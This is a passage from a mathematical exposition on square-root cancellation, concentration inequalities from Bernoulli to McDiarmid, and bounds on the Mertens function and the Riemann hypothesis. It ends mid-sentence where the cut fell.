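# Square-root cancellation and the gap between typical-case and worst-case bounds on sums of many small terms

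## Typical size, true maximum and provable bound

Square-root cancellation is the tendency of a sum of n terms, each of size about 1, to have size about √n when the signs of the terms are unrelated. The positive and negative terms mostly offset each other, so the sum is small compared with n, the size it would have if every term had the same sign. Harper (2025), in *Better than squareroot cancellation in number theory*, calls this a familiar heuristic across much of mathematics. It matters in number theory, the analysis of rounding errors, the study of random matrices and attempts to prove things about neural networks. In each of these fields, people often have good reason to believe that a sum is small long before anyone can prove it.

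### The variance of a sum

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be n fair coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and let S be their sum. The average of S over all outcomes is 0, but that is only because outcomes above and below zero balance, and it gives no idea how far from zero S usually lies. EECS 70's *Variance*, a lecture note from a Berkeley course, therefore works with S² instead. Expanding the square produces n terms of the form Xᵢ² and n(n − 1) products XᵢXⱼ of two different tosses. Every Xᵢ² equals 1. Every product is +1 or −1 with equal probability, because the tosses are independent, so it averages to 0. Writing E for the average over all outcomes,

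E[S²] = n × 1 + n(n − 1) × 0 = n.

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Here the variance is n and the standard deviation is √n.

The calculation uses independence only to show that the products of different terms average to zero. Terms with this weaker property are uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, whatever the size of the terms.

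Against this stands the triangle inequality: the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its terms,

|X₁ + … + Xₙ| ≤ |X₁| + … + |Xₙ|.

For the coin tosses, the right-hand side is n. The inequality holds whatever the signs of the terms. If every sequence of tosses is possible, no smaller bound holds for all of them, because one of those sequences is all heads.

By the triangle inequality, a sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01, has absolute value at most 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. If the signs are independent and equally likely, each term has variance 0.01² = 0.0001, so the sum has variance 1 and standard deviation 1. The worst case is therefore a hundred times the typical size. The central limit theorem says that a sum of many small independent terms has a nearly bell-shaped distribution, so about 95% of the sign patterns give a sum between −2 and 2. Only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns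 (a number with 3,011 digits) reach an absolute value of 100, the one with all plus signs and the one with all minus signs.

EECS 70 warns against confusing the standard deviation with the average distance from zero, which is about 0.8√n for a long run of tosses. The standard deviation could also be much larger than the typical size of S if a few enormous outcomes produced all the variance. Harper rules this out using the fourth power. For independent signs, the average of S⁴ is at most three times the square of the variance, so |S| has at least a 1 in 12 chance of exceeding the standard deviation divided by √2. This makes √n the right order for the typical size of S from below as well as from above.

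Square-root cancellation needs many terms of comparable size. Suppose the terms have fixed sizes a₁, …, aₙ and independent random signs. The typical size of the sum is then √(a₁² + … + aₙ²), while the triangle inequality gives the upper bound |a₁| + … + |aₙ|. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this bound is at most √n times the typical size, and the ratio reaches √n only when all the terms have the same size. If one term is 50 and the other 9,999 are 0.005 each, the worst case is about 100 and the typical size is about 50, because the small terms typically add up to far too little to offset the large one.

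### Correlated terms

A sum of n terms has n squares but n² − n products of different terms, as the lecture on covariance from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out. The products outnumber the squares so heavily that a very small average in each of them can swamp everything else. Let every term have mean zero and variance v, and let every pair have correlation r, which means that XᵢXⱼ averages to rv. Then

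variance of S = nv + n(n − 1)rv = nv × [1 + (n − 1)r].

A correlation of r = 1/n between each pair of terms nearly doubles the variance. In the example of 10,000 terms, this is a correlation of 0.0001, and it raises the typical size from 1 to 1.41. A correlation of 0.01 multiplies the variance by about 101 and raises the typical size to about 10. At r = 1, all the terms move together and the typical size is 100. *Bienaymé's Identity* (2024), an explainer on this formula, describes this as the worst case.

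The next table keeps the terms at ±0.01 and varies their number.

| Number of terms | Typical size, r = 0 | Typical size, r = 0.0001 | Typical size, r = 0.01 | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In the column for r = 0, a hundredfold increase in the number of terms raises the typical size tenfold. With r = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 terms raises it a hundredfold. Once n passes 1/r, the typical size is close to √r times the worst case, so any fixed positive correlation, however small, eventually makes the typical size grow in proportion to n. Terms whose signs agree more often than chance are called aligned.

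Even a weak correlation between terms can make their sum much larger. Suppose a hidden coin toss picks a sign, and each term then agrees with that sign with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. Any two terms then have correlation 0.1² = 0.01, which is enough to raise the typical size of a sum of 10,000 terms from 1 to about 10. An agreement probability of 0.505 gives a correlation of only 0.0001, but this still doubles the variance of the sum compared with independent terms. Detecting a correlation that small from a single pair of terms would require about a hundred million joint observations.

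The same factor appears in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools, rather than individual people, to a treatment. Patients in one hospital share some influence on their outcomes, which acts as the hidden common component. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, calculate that a correlation of 0.01 within each group multiplies the standard error of the estimated treatment effect by about 1.04 with 10 patients per group, 1.41 with 100 and 3.31 with 1,000.

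*Ex. 15.1*, a worked textbook exercise, derives the corresponding formula for an average, rv + (1 − r)v/n. Adding more terms shrinks only the second part. Neuroscientists have used this to explain why single neurons often detect a faint visual stimulus about as well as the whole animal does, although pooling many noisy neurons ought to do much better. According to *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, one explanation is that the noise in different neurons is correlated, which limits the gain from adding more of them.

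The correlation r can be as high as 1, but it cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), because a variance cannot be negative. A random arrangement of exactly 5,000 plus signs and 5,000 minus signs reaches this lower limit, and its sum is always 0.

### Three quantities and the cost of a proof

The example so far has two numbers, 1 and 100, but the worst case involves two separate quantities, the true maximum and the proved bound. The typical size depends on the sum and on how often each case occurs. The true maximum is the largest value of the sum over all allowed cases. A worst-case bound is a number proved to be at least the true maximum, and how low it can go depends on how much work the prover can put in. The bound's looseness is the ratio of the proved bound to the true maximum.

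When all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sign patterns are allowed, the triangle inequality gives a bound of 100, which equals the true maximum, so the bound's looseness is 1, the best possible. The factor of a hundred between the typical size and the maximum is therefore a property of the sum, and a better proof cannot remove it.

Now suppose the only patterns allowed are those that a computer program produces by expanding a seed of 200 binary digits into 10,000 signs. The triangle inequality still gives 100. If the 2²⁰⁰ patterns behaved like independent coin tosses, the largest sum among them would be about 17. This estimate is heuristic. It assumes the signs are unrelated because nobody has pointed out a relation, and a single seed that produced all plus signs would refute it. Checking every seed would mean computing about 10⁶⁰ sums, so unless the program has some structure that a proof can exploit, 100 may be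 the best bound anyone can establish, even though it is perhaps 6 times the true maximum. A better proof could close this second gap, between the true maximum and the provable bound.

Harper notes that in many problems "typical" refers to most members of a family of sums, while in others mathematicians expect one specific sum to cancel by itself. If a specific sum consists of 10,000 known signs, a computer can prove its exact value with 9,999 additions, whether or not the signs look random. But the specific sums of number theory run up to an arbitrary limit x, so a theorem about them has to cover infinitely many sums, and a finite number of additions cannot check them all.

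Even a single sum can have too many terms to add, and good estimates of its positive and negative parts may not determine its value. *Cancellation is a pain* (2015) gives an example from quantum computing. The amplitude for a circuit to accept its input (the number whose squared size is the probability of acceptance) equals a difference of two counts divided by √(2ʰ), where h is the number of gates of one basic kind. Each count can be as high as 2ʰ, but an amplitude is never larger than 1, so the counts differ by at most √(2ʰ). With h = 100, the counts can be near 10³⁰ while their difference is at most about 10¹⁵. An estimate of each count accurate to one part in a million can then be off by about 10²⁴, a billion times the largest possible difference.

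### Vectors, matrices and two norms

Most of the sums that cause trouble come in batches, and a batch is usually written as a matrix, which is a rectangular table of numbers. A vector is a list of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a new vector. Each entry of the new vector is the sum of the entries in one row of the matrix, each multiplied by the matching entry of the original vector. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns therefore represents 1,024 sums of 1,024 terms each, all using the same input vector.

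The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch the length of a vector, so it measures the worst case. It equals the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It can be computed in one pass through the matrix, and it is never smaller than the operator norm. It also determines the typical case. If the input is a vector of n random signs, applying the variance calculation to each row shows that the typical stretch is the Frobenius norm divided by √n.

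Two matrices with the same Frobenius norm can have very different operator norms. Consider two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns. The first has a 1 in every position. The second, due to James Joseph Sylvester, is built from the single entry 1 by repeating one step ten times: replace the current matrix with four copies of itself arranged in a square, and reverse every sign in the bottom right copy. Any two different rows of the result agree in exactly half their positions. Both matrices have Frobenius norm √(1,024²) = 1,024, and both stretch a random sign vector by a factor of about 32. Sylvester's matrix stretches every vector by exactly 32, so its operator norm is 32. The all-ones matrix stretches the all-ones vector by 1,024, so its operator norm is 1,024.

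Suppose we assign a sign to each row and column of a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, multiply each entry by its row and column signs, and add up all 1,048,576 results. There are 2²⁰⁴⁸ ways to choose the signs. A sign vector with 1,024 entries has length 32, so the total is at most 32 × 32 times the matrix's operator norm.

| | Sylvester's matrix | All-ones matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size over random signs | 1,024 | 1,024 |
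| True maximum | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Bound from the operator norm | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Bound from the Frobenius norm | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Bound from the triangle inequality | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The typical sizes agree because in both cases the million terms are uncorrelated, although they are not independent. The true maxima differ by a factor of 32, but the Frobenius norm and the triangle inequality give the same bounds in both cases because they depend only on the sizes of the entries. For Sylvester's matrix, these bounds are 32 times the true maximum, while the operator norm gives the maximum exactly.

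That exactness is unusual, since for a general matrix the operator norm bound lies above the true maximum. No known method finds the true maximum for every matrix in time polynomial in n. The large number of cases does not by itself explain this difficulty, because the operator norm is a maximum over infinitely many vectors and standard software computes it quickly.

Bounds also get looser when the output of one batch of sums becomes the input of another. When Sylvester's matrix is applied to a vector of signs, no output entry can exceed 1,024, and an input that copies one of the rows reaches that value. Applying the matrix again returns the original vector multiplied by 1,024, so still no entry exceeds 1,024. Using the triangle inequality at each step gives a bound of only 1,024², or 1,048,576. Each step's bound is exact when taken alone, but the combined bound is too large by a factor of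 1,024 after two steps and more than a million after four.

This happens because no single input is worst for both steps. An input that raises one output entry of the first step to 1,024 leaves all the others at 0, but the bound for the second step allows for 1,024 entries of that size, with whichever signs make the result largest. Here a prover can avoid this looseness in the bound by multiplying the two matrices together before bounding anything. This does not work if a nonlinear operation, such as replacing every negative entry with zero, comes between the two steps, because no single matrix then describes the whole computation.

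## Concentration inequalities and the independence they need, 1733 to the 1960s

The variance shows that a sum of n independent signs usually has size about √n, but not how rare the exceptions are. A concentration inequality bounds the probability that a random sum lies far from its mean. The strongest of these inequalities require much more independence than the variance formula does.

### Approximations without error bounds

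Jacob Bernoulli proved the first result of this kind, published in 1713 after his death. In one example, an event has probability 3/5, and he wanted enough trials to make the odds at least 1,000 to 1 that its observed frequency falls within 1/50 of 3/5. His formula gives about 25,500 trials. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, found with modern software that the smallest sufficient number is 6,491.

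De Moivre, in *On the Law of Normal Probability*, a paper he gave privately to friends in 1733, complained that Bernoulli and his nephew Nicolaus had found only "very wide limits". He approximated the probabilities themselves. In n fair tosses, the probability of n/2 + l heads is about e^(−2l²/n) times the probability of n/2 heads, which gives the bell-shaped normal curve. By adding up the area under this curve, he found that the number of heads lies within ½√n of n/2 with probability 0.682688. In 3,600 tosses, that means between 1,770 and 1,830 heads. Doubling the distance allowed from n/2 raises the odds to 21 to 1, and tripling it raises them to 369 to 1. If heads counts as +1 and tails as −1, a deviation of ½√n heads is a sum of √n, or one standard deviation.

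The normal approximation gives 6,498 trials for Bernoulli's example, which is almost exact. But an approximation guarantees nothing without a bound on its error. Pafnuty Chebyshev raised this objection to a proof by Siméon Denis Poisson in his 1846 paper *Démonstration Élémentaire d'une Proposition Générale de la Théorie des Probabilités*. Chebyshev fully proved his own bound, which according to Seneta gives 12,242 trials.

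Later mathematicians bounded the error of the normal approximation, but their bounds help little with rare events. Seneta quotes a 1937 bound by James Uspensky. For 10,000 fair tosses, it leaves an uncertainty of about 0.00008 in the probability, even after explicit corrections. The chance of a deviation of five standard deviations is only about 0.0000006, less than a hundredth of that uncertainty.

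### Chebyshev's inequality

Chebyshev's inequality applies to any random quantity X with mean μ and finite variance. For every t > 0,

Pr(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ variance of X / t².

The proof uses a simpler fact, now called Markov's inequality. If U is never negative, then Pr(U ≥ u) is at most the average of U divided by u, because the outcomes with U ≥ u alone contribute at least u × Pr(U ≥ u) to the average. Setting U = (X − μ)² and u = t² gives Chebyshev's inequality. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé published this argument in 1853 and Chebyshev in 1867, so Seneta names the inequality after both.

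For 10,000 independent terms of ±0.01, the sum has variance 1, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance that its absolute value reaches 5 is at most 1/25, or 4%. The true chance is tens of thousands of times smaller. In Bernoulli's example, Chebyshev's inequality would require 600,600 trials, over twenty times as many as Bernoulli's own formula. The inequality is this weak because it uses only the variances of the terms and the lack of correlation between them.

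### Hoeffding's inequality and the exponential moment

Much better bounds come from applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the sum instead of its square. Seneta traces this method to a 1924 paper by Sergei Bernstein and thinks it may be the first use. In 1963, Wassily Hoeffding used the method to prove a bound that needs only independence and a known range for each term. As MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it, if X₁, …, Xₙ are independent and each Xᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, then their sum S satisfies

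Pr(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / [(b₁ − a₁)² + … + (bₙ − aₙ)²]).

The proof is short when every term has mean zero and lies between −c and c. Choose any s > 0. The sum reaches t exactly when exp(sS) reaches exp(st), so by Markov's inequality

Pr(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st) × E[exp(sS)].

The average on the right is the exponential moment. Since exp(sS) is the product of the n factors exp(sXᵢ), and the terms are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. It remains to bound one factor. The curve exp(sx) bends upwards, so between −c and c it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints:

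exp(sx) ≤ cosh(sc) + (x/c) sinh(sc),

where cosh(y) is half of exp(y) + exp(−y), and sinh(y) is half of exp(y) − exp(−y). Replace x by Xᵢ and take averages. The second term vanishes because Xᵢ has mean zero, which leaves cosh(sc). Comparing power series term by term shows that cosh(y) ≤ exp(y²/2). Each factor therefore averages at most exp(s²c²/2), and

Pr(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−st + ns²c²/2).

The right-hand side is smallest at s = t/(nc²), where it equals exp(−t²/(2nc²)). This is Hoeffding's bound for terms of range 2c. If the ranges are not centred on the mean, each factor needs a slightly finer estimate, but the rest of the proof is the same.

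With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the product nc² is 1. The chance that the sum reaches 5 is at most exp(−12.5), or about 3.7 in a million, and the chance that it reaches either 5 or −5 is at most twice that, about 7.5 in a million. The true figure is about 0.6 in a million, so the bound is more than ten times too high, but Chebyshev's bound of 4% is about 5,000 times higher than Hoeffding's. In Bernoulli's example, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 9,503 trials are enough. Bentkus (2004) writes in *On Hoeffding's inequalities* that nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

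### Small variances and heavy tails

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of each term and ignores its variance, so its bound is loose when terms are usually much smaller than their limits. Suppose each of 10,000 independent terms is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise +0.01 or −0.01 with equal chance. The standard deviation of the sum is 0.1, so a sum of 1 is ten standard deviations from the mean. Hoeffding's bound on the chance of reaching ±1 is about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

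Bernstein's inequality handles this case. If the terms are independent with mean zero, none exceeds K in absolute value, and V is the sum of their variances, then

Pr(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (2V + 2Kt/3)).

Here it gives about 1 in 10¹⁶. The inequality also has a more general form, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bernstein inequality* dates to 1911. This form allows unbounded terms but limits how fast the averages of their higher powers can grow. The same encyclopedia's *Bernstein, Sergei Natanovich* traces the name to the 1924 paper and notes that the name covers several inequalities.

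The exponential bound fails without some limit on large terms, because a single one can make the sum large. Suppose each of the original 10,000 terms has a 1 in 100 million chance of being +10 or −10 instead of ±0.01. The variance of the sum rises by only 1%, and its typical size hardly changes. But there is now a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of the terms is ±10, and the sum then almost certainly lies beyond 5 or −5.

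With even heavier tails, square-root cancellation disappears. Terms that are symmetric about zero and exceed x in absolute value with probability 1/x^1.5 for every x above 1 have infinite variance. Among a million such terms, the largest is typically about 10,000 in size, and so is the sum, whereas √n is only 1,000. The average still tends to zero as the number of terms grows. As Seneta recounts, Andrey Markov proved in 1913 that the law of large numbers does not need finite variances, and in 1929 Aleksandr Khinchin showed that independent terms with the same distribution need only a finite mean.

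### Pairwise independence

Terms are pairwise independent when any two of them are independent, even if three or more together are not. Pavel Nekrasov pointed out in 1902 that this is enough for Chebyshev's argument, since the variance involves only products of two terms. Seneta has little doubt that Nekrasov also believed the law of large numbers required pairwise independence. Markov refuted this with the first Markov chain, a sequence in which each term depends on the one before it but the averages still converge.

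Hoeffding's proof needs more than pairwise independence, because the exponential moment involves products of any number of terms. A standard example shows how badly the bound can fail with pairwise independence alone. It starts with k fair coin tosses, each recorded as a bit, 0 or 1. Every non-empty set of these bits is given a sign, which is +1 if the set contains an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. There are n = 2ᵏ − 1 such signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Any two are independent, because their product is the sign for the set of bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and this averages to zero.

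If all k bits are 0, every sign is +1 and the sum is n. In every other case, exactly half of all 2ᵏ subsets, counting the empty one, contain an even number of ones, so the signs of all the subsets add up to 0. Leaving out the empty set, whose sign is always +1, makes the sum −1. The sum is therefore −1 except with probability 1/(n + 1), when it is n. Its variance is

n/(n + 1) × 1 + 1/(n + 1) × n² = n,

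exactly as for independent signs. The possible outcomes are the rows of Sylvester's matrix with the first column removed.

With k = 13, there are 8,191 signs. If each contributes ±0.01 to the sum, the standard deviation is about 0.9. The sum is almost always −0.01, but with probability 1 in 8,192 it is 81.91. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of reaching 81.91 by 1 in 8,191, so pairwise independence allows practically no improvement on it. Applying Hoeffding's inequality here by mistake would put the chance below 1 in 10¹⁷⁷⁸.

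Between these extremes, one can assume that any four terms are independent, or any six. If any four are independent, the average of S⁴ is at most three times the square of the variance, and Markov's inequality applied to S⁴ then gives a better bound than Chebyshev's. If any six are independent, the average of S⁶ is at most fifteen times the cube of the variance. The table compares the results for 10,000 fair signs, each worth ±0.01.

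| Assumption | Bound on the chance that the sum reaches 5 or −5 |
|---|---|
| Each sign is fair | 1 |
| Any two signs are independent | 0.04 |
| Any four signs are independent | 0.0048 |
| Any six signs are independent | 0.00096 |
| All signs are independent | 0.0000075 |

The bound in the first row is exact, since all 10,000 signs could be copies of one coin toss.

### Martingale differences

Full independence is sufficient but not necessary for the exponential bound. Azuma (1967), in *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables*, used a weaker condition, that the product of any set of different terms averages to zero. The straight-line bound in Hoeffding's proof, which Azuma also uses, shows why this is enough. Multiplying the n bounds together gives a constant plus multiples of such products, which average to zero and leave only the constant. The parity example violates the condition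 once there are three signs. With two bits, the third sign is the product of the first two, so the product of all three is always 1.

Terms satisfy the condition if each has mean zero given the values of all the earlier ones. Such terms are martingale differences, and their running total is a martingale. If the i-th term never exceeds cᵢ in absolute value, Azuma's inequality gives

Pr(S ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / [2(c₁² + … + cₙ²)]).

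Devroye (1991) gives the proof one term at a time. Conditional on the earlier terms, the last factor exp(sXₙ) has mean at most exp(s²cₙ²/2). Taking this constant outside the expectation leaves the same problem with n − 1 terms, and the step repeats until none remain.

Suppose a gambler bets on 10,000 fair coin tosses, choosing a stake between 0 and 0.01 before each one and using the earlier results however she likes. Her gains and losses are not independent, because their sizes depend on what came before. But each toss is fair whatever the earlier results, so her chance of finishing at least 5 ahead is at most exp(−12.5), the same bound as for fixed stakes. If she stakes 0.01 every time, stopping when she is 5 ahead roughly doubles her chance, from 3 to 6 in 10 million. Vovk (2007), in *Hoeffding's inequality in game-theoretic probability*, observes that Hoeffding's original proof remains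 valid when probability theory is built on betting games of this kind.

Martingale differences that are always +1 or −1 are the same thing as independent fair signs, so the extra generality matters only when the sizes of the terms vary. Before 1967, Weingarten's *On the Probability of Large Deviations for Sums of Bounded Chance Variables* had already improved an exponential bound by David Blackwell for bounded martingale differences. Weingarten's version bounds the chance that the average of the terms is large at any point after a given time, not only at one moment.

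Colin McDiarmid's inequality of 1989 extends the method from sums to other functions. Let f depend on n independent inputs, and suppose that changing the i-th input alone never changes f by more than cᵢ. Then, in the form given by Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*,

Pr(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

To prove it, we reveal the inputs one at a time and track the expected value of f given those revealed so far. This expected value is a martingale that starts at E[f] and ends at f, and its i-th step has a range of at most cᵢ.

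For example, if 10,000 balls are thrown independently into 10,000 boxes, the expected number of empty boxes is about 3,679. Whether one box is empty depends on the others, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a sum over boxes. But moving one ball changes the count by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality the chance that the count differs from its mean by 250 or more is at most 7.5 in a million.

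The condition on f has to hold for every possible input, including inputs that almost never occur, so the probabilistic theorem depends on a worst-case calculation. *An extension of Mcdiarmid's inequality* (2015) requires the condition to hold only on a set of inputs with high probability, and shows that f then concentrates around its average over that set.

### The largest of many sums

A bound often has to cover many sums at once. The usual tool is the union bound, which Seneta traces to George Boole's 1854 book. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related.

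Take M sums of N terms, where each term is +1 or −1 and the terms within each sum are independent. By Hoeffding's inequality, each sum reaches ±t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(2N)). The chance that any of them does is then at most

2M exp(−t²/(2N)),

which falls below 1 once t exceeds √(2N ln(2M)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The average size of the largest sum obeys the same limit. Let L be the largest of the M absolute values. For any s > 0, exp(sL) is at most the sum of exp(sS) and exp(−sS) over all M sums S, so its average is at most 2M exp(s²N/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential, so taking logarithms gives

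E[L] ≤ ln(2M)/s + sN/2.

Choosing s = √(2 ln(2M)/N) makes the right-hand side √(2N ln(2M)). This bound holds even if the M sums are not independent of each other. If they are independent, and M is large but far smaller than 2ᴺ, the true value is close to the bound.

The logarithm makes extra sums cheap. The next table returns to 10,000 terms of ±0.01, for which the triangle inequality gives 100.

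| Number of sums | Bound on the average size of the largest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 |
| 2²⁰⁰ | 16.7 |
| 2²⁰⁰⁰ | 52.7 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 117.7 |

The earlier heuristic estimate of 17 for a program with 2²⁰⁰ seeds comes from the third row. The program's output is not actually random.

The last row covers all 2ⁿ sign patterns. Each pattern defines a sum, found by multiplying the entries of the same vector of n random signs by the pattern's signs and adding the products. Any single sum has typical size √n, but the formula for the largest sum gives √(2n(n + 1) ln 2), or about 1.18n. The cancellation has disappeared, and the bound is worse than the triangle inequality's bound of n. The union bound over 2ⁿ patterns requires each one to fail with probability below 2⁻ⁿ, which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only for deviations of order n.

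A better inequality would remove at most the factor 1.18, because one of the patterns always matches the vector's signs exactly and gives a sum of n. The bound is smaller relative to the number of terms when there are more random terms for each choice of sign. An n × n table of random signs, with a free choice of sign for each row and column, has n² terms but only 2²ⁿ patterns, and the same formula gives growth like n^1.5 instead of n².

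## Sums over the integers: conjectured and proven cancellation since 1885

Concentration inequalities apply to random variables. The terms in the classic sums of number theory are fixed, so a proof that they cancel cannot rely on independence.

The best-known example is M(x), the sum of the Möbius function μ(n) over all positive integers n up to x. The function is 1 at n = 1 and 0 whenever the square of a prime divides n. For every other n, it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(6) = 1, μ(30) = −1 and μ(12) = 0. The first ten values are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, so M(10) = −1.

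The triangle inequality bounds |M(x)| by the number of non-zero terms, which is about 0.61x. The actual values are far smaller.

| x | M(x) | √x | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 61 |
| 10,000 | −23 | 100 | 6,083 |
| 1,000,000 | 212 | 1,000 | 607,926 |
| 10⁸ | 1,928 | 10,000 | 60,792,694 |
| 10¹⁰ | −33,722 | 100,000 | 6,079,270,942 |

### The Riemann hypothesis as a bound on a sum

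The Riemann zeta function is ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the complex number s has real part above 1, and a standard extension defines it for every other s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many points with real part between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros in the second group all have real part exactly 1/2. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true if and only if, for every ε > 0, |M(x)| is at most a constant times x^(1/2+ε).

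The connection comes from multiplying ζ(s) by the sum of μ(n)/nˢ over all n. The coefficient of 1/nˢ in the product is the sum of μ(d) over the divisors d of n. For n = 6, this is μ(1) + μ(2) + μ(3) + μ(6) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and it is 0 for every other n above 1 as well. The product is therefore 1, and the sum of μ(n)/nˢ equals 1/ζ(s). Replacing each μ(n) by M(n) − M(n − 1) and rearranging gives

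1/ζ(s) = s ∫₁^∞ M(x) / x^(s+1) dx.

If |M(x)| is at most a constant times x^(1/2+ε), this integral converges whenever s has real part above 1/2 + ε. Then 1/ζ(s) is finite there, so ζ(s) cannot be zero. If the bound holds for every ε > 0, no zero has real part above 1/2. The zeros with real part between 0 and 1 lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2, so none of them has real part below 1/2 either.

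J. E. Littlewood proved the harder converse in 1912. He showed that, under the hypothesis, 1/ζ(s) grows slowly enough to the right of the line Re(s) = 1/2 for an inverse formula to give a bound on M(x). The same argument shows that if no zero has real part above θ, then |M(x)| is at most of order x^(θ+ε) for every ε > 0. A zero with real part θ rules out a bound with any exponent below θ.

Before October 2026, nobody could exclude zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. In The News' *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes the region then known to contain no zeros as one that gets thinner with height. Its best version came from Ivan Vinogradov and Nikolai Korobov, who worked independently in 1958. It gives a bound of order

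x × exp(−c (ln x)^(3/5) / (ln ln x)^(1/5))

for some constant c > 0. This is smaller than x, but for large x it exceeds x^(1−δ) for every fixed δ > 0. Even with c = 1, it saves a factor of only about 10⁸ at x = 10¹⁰⁰, where square-root cancellation saves 10⁵⁰.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The bound of order x^(1/2+ε), which mathematicians had believed for more than a century, is therefore a theorem.

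### The Mertens conjecture

In 1885, Thomas Stieltjes claimed in a letter to Charles Hermite that he could prove |M(x)| was at most a constant times √x. He also conjectured that the constant could be 1. Even with an unspecified constant, the bound implies the Riemann hypothesis and more. Stieltjes never published a proof, and nobody found one in his papers after his death.

Franz Mertens made the same conjecture, |M(x)| < √x for all x > 1, in 1897, after computing M(x) up to 10,000. Robert von Sterneck later extended the computation to 5 million and proposed that |M(n)| stays below ½√n for n > 200. His bound fails at n = 7,766,842,813, more than 1,500 times the largest value he checked. *On proving an Inequality of Ramanujan using Explicit Order Estimates* (2024) gives M(n) = 50,286 there, while ½√n is about 44,065. No direct computation has found a counterexample to Mertens's own inequality,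 and *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture* (Hurst, 2016) covered every x up to 10¹⁶.

A comparison with coin tosses nevertheless gave reason to doubt the conjecture. By the law of the iterated logarithm, which Khinchin proved in 1924, the size of a running sum of n independent fair signs almost surely comes near √(2n ln ln n) infinitely often, so its ratio to √n is unbounded. For this reason, *Randomness of Mobius coefficents and brownian motion* (2021) describes the failure of Mertens's inequality as hardly surprising.

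But in the tables, M(x) stays much closer to zero than the coin-toss model predicts, which gave people a reason to doubt the model. If the non-zero values of μ were replaced by independent fair signs, the sum would have standard deviation 0.78√x, and at any given large x it would break Mertens's bound with probability about 1 in 5. The chance of it staying within the bound all the way from 200 to 10¹⁶ would be less than one in a million.

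The zeros of ζ explain why Mertens's inequality holds over such a long range and why it eventually fails. If the Riemann hypothesis holds and no zero is a repeated root, M(x)/√x is a sum of waves in ln x, one for each zero with positive imaginary part, plus an error that tends to zero. (If either assumption failed, M(x)/√x would be unbounded and Mertens's conjecture would be false anyway.) The tallest wave has height about 0.18 and the next about 0.08. The sum can reach 1 only if many waves come close to their peaks together, which happens very rarely.

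Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture in 1985 by showing that M(x)/√x rises above 1.06 for some arbitrarily large x and falls below −1.009 for others. *A new upper bound on the smallest counterexample to the Mertens conjecture* (Rozmarynowycz and Kim, 2023) explains that Odlyzko and te Riele turned the search for aligned waves into a search for short vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions), for which a fast algorithm had recently appeared. Best and Trudgian later improved the constants to 1.6383 and −1.6383, and Hurst to 1.826054 and −1.837625.

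None of these results gives a specific x at which the conjecture fails. Combined with a theorem of János Pintz, the 1985 data imply that the smallest counterexample is below exp(3.21 × 10⁶⁴). Later searches lowered this bound to exp(1.59 × 10⁴⁰) in 2006, exp(1.004 × 10³³) in 2014 and, in Rozmarynowycz and Kim's paper, exp(1.017 × 10²⁹). The smallest counterexample is expected to be far lower still. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) includes a calculation in which |M(x)|/√x reaches 1 when ½√(ln ln ln x) does, near exp(5.15 × 10²³), a number with about 2 × 10²³ digits.

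The tables could reveal little because the expression ½√(ln ln ln x) looks almost constant over the whole range that anyone has computed. It is 0.45 at Mertens's limit of 10,000, 0.50 at von Sterneck's limit of 5 million and 0.57 at Hurst's limit of 10¹⁶.

Stieltjes's weaker claim, that some constant works, remains open. Most experts think it is false. A conjecture by Steve Gonek, quoted in *Picking up the partial sums of the Möbius function problem* (2026), allows |M(x)| to grow as fast as √x (ln ln ln x)^(5/4). The proved bounds are much larger. Given the Riemann hypothesis, a method due to Kannan Soundararajan leads to a bound of order

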